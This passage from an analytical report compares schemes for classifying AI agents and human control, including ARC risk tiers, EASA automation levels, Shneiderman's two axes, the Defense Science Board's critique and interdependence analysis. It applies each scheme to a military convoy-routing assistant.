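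*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has already adopted the five levels for rating risk. The assessor selects the level that seems to fit. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how many people a failure would affect and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. These scores record consequences, which the old scales ignore. For example, a meal schedule and a convoy order can both come from a level 4 recommendation, but only a mistake in the convoy order can get drivers killed.

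A single 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that low scores could not average away a serious risk, but it also means that one disputed score can decide the result. The basic convoy assistant would score mostly 1s and 2s, since it only advises and the captain sends the order. One assessor might call the overnight reports "internal or confidential," which scores 2 and makes the assistant medium risk, requiring controls such as enhanced monitoring. Another might call them "regulated," which scores 3 and makes it high risk, requiring controls such as validation by an outside party.

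### Official levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has four levels of its own. EASA (2026) set them out in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0. Non-decisional information automation | Acquires and analyzes information without direct interaction with the end user or a link to decisions |
| 1. Augmentation and assistance | Supports a person in acquiring information, analyzing it or making decisions |
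| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight |
| 3. Advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

EASA is still revising its text on these levels. It published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, which cover the same two levels according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. On June 3, 2026, it proposed a third issue of the guidance, with comments due by August 12. In the announcement, EASA (2026) described Level 3 operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

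EASA's wording closely follows the four-stage model of acquisition, analysis, decision and action. But the four-stage model assigns each stage its own level of automation, while EASA places the stages on a single scale. An assistant that only summarizes the captain's twelve reports and one that recommends Route B are both at Level 1, so that level alone doesn't distinguish analysis from decision. EASA's sublevels do, with Level 1A for human augmentation and Level 1B for human assistance in making decisions. The convoy answer is at Level 1B.

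Two coders would probably agree that the basic assistant is at Level 1. They might disagree once it can send the order with the captain's approval. She still makes the decision, which suggests Level 1, but the system carries out the action under her oversight, which suggests Level 2.

EASA's guidance on checking a tool's output is more useful to a headquarters than its ladder. For AI tools used by approved aviation organizations, EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the organization should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. In the convoy case, the assistant is at level 4 on the ten-level scale whether or not anyone checks its output. But if an engineer works out the bridge's load limit separately, the assistant's second sentence can do almost no harm. If the captain relies on that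 sentence alone, the headquarters needs evidence that the assistant judges bridges well.

### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, each running from low to high, and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both when tasks are complex and poorly understood.

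His clearest example is pain relief in a hospital. A plain drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little patient control. A machine that sets the dose from sensor readings adds automation but leaves the patient almost no control. A trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The fourth design keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose. It also provides the patient with an explanation of its limits, and a control center monitors hundreds of pumps.

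In the convoy example, a standing order to take Route B every day at 0500 resembles the drip, and an agent that picks a road and sends the trucks resembles the automatic machine. An order form that rejects any road the engineers have closed resembles the trigger with its lockout. In the fourth design, the captain changes the deadline or moves a checkpoint on a map, and the assistant recalculates the routes and redrafts the order while she watches. That design and the basic convoy answer are both at level 4 of the old scale, because each suggests one route that she can refuse. They differ on the second axis, because she can shape the route in the fourth design but can only accept or reject the one in the basic answer.

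*Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses the same axes to define "excessive autonomy" as high autonomy with low human control, and warns that this combination blurs responsibility and encourages people to defer to the machine. By that definition, the agent that sends the trucks has too much autonomy. The basic assistant is harder to place, because coders could rate the captain's control as high, since nothing moves without her, or as low, since she received one road, one departure time and a dozen details she never chose. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of both axes.

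He also unfairly reads the four-stage model as implying that full automation is the goal. For high-risk decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to automate no further than suggesting one option. The trade-off he rejects is also real for some choices. If software sends the order without waiting for the captain, she cannot stop it beforehand, however good the display is.

### The Pentagon's advisers against levels

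*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, makes the bluntest case for giving up levels. Its task force, which mostly studied unmanned vehicles, reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers and even counterproductive, because they directed attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. The task force also observed that a mission consists of many functions running at once, some delegated and some not, so a system can be at several levels at the same time. The convoy assistant is likewise at one level for its searches and another for its recommendation.

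The Board wanted program managers to examine each design by echelon, by mission phase, and by the trade-offs that automation creates. In the convoy case, the first two reveal a problem that no rating of the answer would show. The assistant works for a captain at division headquarters, but the convoy commander is the one who will find Route B flooded. The assistant helps before departure, and nobody has decided who will replan, or with what tool, once the trucks are on the road.

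One of the five trade-offs is between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer applies. A finished order with checkpoints favors efficiency. But the trade-offs are too loosely defined for coders to apply consistently, and the Board itself mixed up two of them. In its table, "impact" concerns centralized or distributed action and "perspectives" concerns local or global views, but in its text the descriptions are swapped.

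### Interdependence analysis

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich offer a more practical replacement. The analyst divides the work into steps and asks, for each one, what each party must be able to observe about the other, predict about it, and direct. The full method also rates how well each party could do the step alone and how the other could help. A short version for the convoy question looks like this:

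| Step | What the captain needs | What has to reach the assistant | What to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select reports | To observe which of the twelve it used | Any report that arrives after the first answer | A list of used and unused reports, with an alert when a new one arrives |
| Judge the bridge | To observe that no report gives a load limit | The engineer's answer, once she has it | A mark on inferred claims, and a place to correct them |
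| Weigh delay against attack | To direct the weighing | The hour at which the brigade runs out of ammunition | A deadline she can edit |
| Recommend a route | To predict what would change the recommendation | Any road she has already ruled out | A button that repeats the question with one fact changed |
| Send the order | To predict when it will go, and to direct its release and recall | Her approval of this exact version | An approval that lapses if anyone edits the order |

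The third column is the main gain over the list of ten levels, which cannot show that the assistant lacks information the captain has. The table also accounts for changes over time. If a report of flooding arrives at 0430, the previous night's recommendation stays at level 4 on the list, but the first row of the table shows that somebody has to reconsider the question.

Shneiderman rejects this method's premise that computers can be teammates or partners. The dispute matters little here, because a designer can build everything in the last column and still regard the assistant as a tool.

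The table's length is a bigger problem. Five steps, two parties and three questions give 30 entries, and treating each of the order's dozen choices as a separate step would give 72. Two analysts could also divide the work differently and so find different needs. The table would cover a conversation about the convoy, but if the captain then asked about medical evacuation, somebody would have to write a new one.

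### One control loop for officer and machine

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, start from the control loop that engineers use for a thermostat. A technician running an industrial oven reads its temperature, compares it with a target, and turns a dial to close the gap. An automatic controller does the same. Schrills and Franke treat a person and an AI system working on the same task as parts of one loop, and they judge the arrangement by three qualities.

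Input adequacy means the two have enough correct information between them to do the task. Reference consonance means their objectives and methods do not contradict each other. Output operativity means both can act in a way that benefits the task.

The convoy answer looks best on the third quality, because the captain can use the draft order immediately. It does badly on the first, because neither she nor the assistant has a report about Route B. Its rating on the second is unknown, because the assistant never disclosed how it weighed delay against attack. An order that is easier to send leaves less time for anyone to notice the missing report, a danger that this profile shows and a level of automation cannot.

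Schrills and Franke also separate the actual quality of the input from how good it seems to the user. People correct a problem when they sense one, as when programmers add tests and logs to supply information a coding assistant cannot see. A captain who reads "no reported obstacles" has no reason to sense a problem, so she has no reason to correct the input. The model leads to specific design features, including a summary of the information the system has, a control for the weight of each goal, and two to four distinct options with a preview and an undo button. The undo button can reverse an edit to a paragraph, but it cannot reverse the departure of trucks.

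Schrills and Franke describe the model as a conceptual framework that nobody has fully validated. They leave open whether the three qualities are independent, how to measure them, and whether they predict behavior better than existing measures such as trust.

### How the replacements compare

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether coders agree when they apply any of these schemes to a staff assistant, so the verdicts below are based on the convoy case.

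| Scheme | Do coders agree? | Does the class last? | Does it predict error? | What does a designer learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User roles | Doubtful for answers, likelier for permissions | Only where software fixes the role | Untested | Which controls the user needs |
| ARC tiers | One disputed score can change the tier | Until the tools or the use change | Grades harm, not human error | Which safeguards to add |
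| EASA levels | Likely at Level 1, doubtful near Level 2 | Yes, for a fixed function | Untested | How much evidence to collect |
| Two axes | Doubtful without measures | No, since a prompt can change both | Only in broad terms | To add control along with automation |
| Defense Science Board's three views | Doubtful | For one mission | Lists possible side effects | Which trade-offs to examine |
| Interdependence analysis | If analysts divide the task alike | For one task | Shows where an error could go unseen | Specific displays and controls |
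| Control loop | Unknown | No, since each new report can change the input | Gives hypotheses to test | Which weakness to fix first |

A headquarters could test agreement itself in an afternoon. Two officers would each code 100 exchanges from the assistant's logs without conferring. Suppose they choose the same role in 70, and each of them uses "operator" for 60 exchanges and "approver" for 40. Coders who assigned those labels at random would still agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

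kappa = (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

The officers achieved less than two-fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance, so a rule that applied only to approvers would cover different exchanges depending on who coded them.

The old taxonomies do more to predict human error than any of their replacements. Degree of automation at least yields a forecast that an experiment can contradict, and Jamieson and Skraaning could argue that their experiment did. An interdependence table shows where the captain could miss an error, but doesn't estimate how often she will.

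### The case for keeping levels

David Kaber and Mica Endsley, whose list of levels the drilling engineers had also found useless, both defended levels of automation in 2018. Kaber accepted that the frameworks rest on assumptions that need examining, but argued for refining them. Endsley argued for keeping them, and in the title of her article she called level of automation "a key aspect of autonomy design."

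The convoy case supports Endsley's view in cases where an agent can act. The last row of the interdependence table leaves open when the order may go out, and the possible answers are levels 5, 6 and 7 of the old scale.

Designers who avoid levels still tend to need the distinctions behind them. Shneiderman calls Endsley's design guidelines "thoughtful," and one of them is to automate routine tasks rather than "higher-level cognitive functions." A designer following that guideline must first sort the functions, much as in the four-stage model. Schrills and Franke want to move away from choosing a degree of automation, but they accept that there may eventually be "meaningful levels of integration."

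The defenders also answer the Defense Science Board, which mainly criticized using levels as a roadmap for developing vehicles. The Board itself said Sheridan's taxonomy was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission, and they argue that the failure of the roadmaps does not discredit that use.

Kaber's position is harder to defend for a conversational answer, because refinement has no obvious stopping point. A headquarters could rate each of the order's dozen choices separately, which would be more accurate than rating the whole order a single 4. But the list would be longer than the interdependence table, and a designer still couldn't learn from it that the captain needs to see which reports mention Route B.
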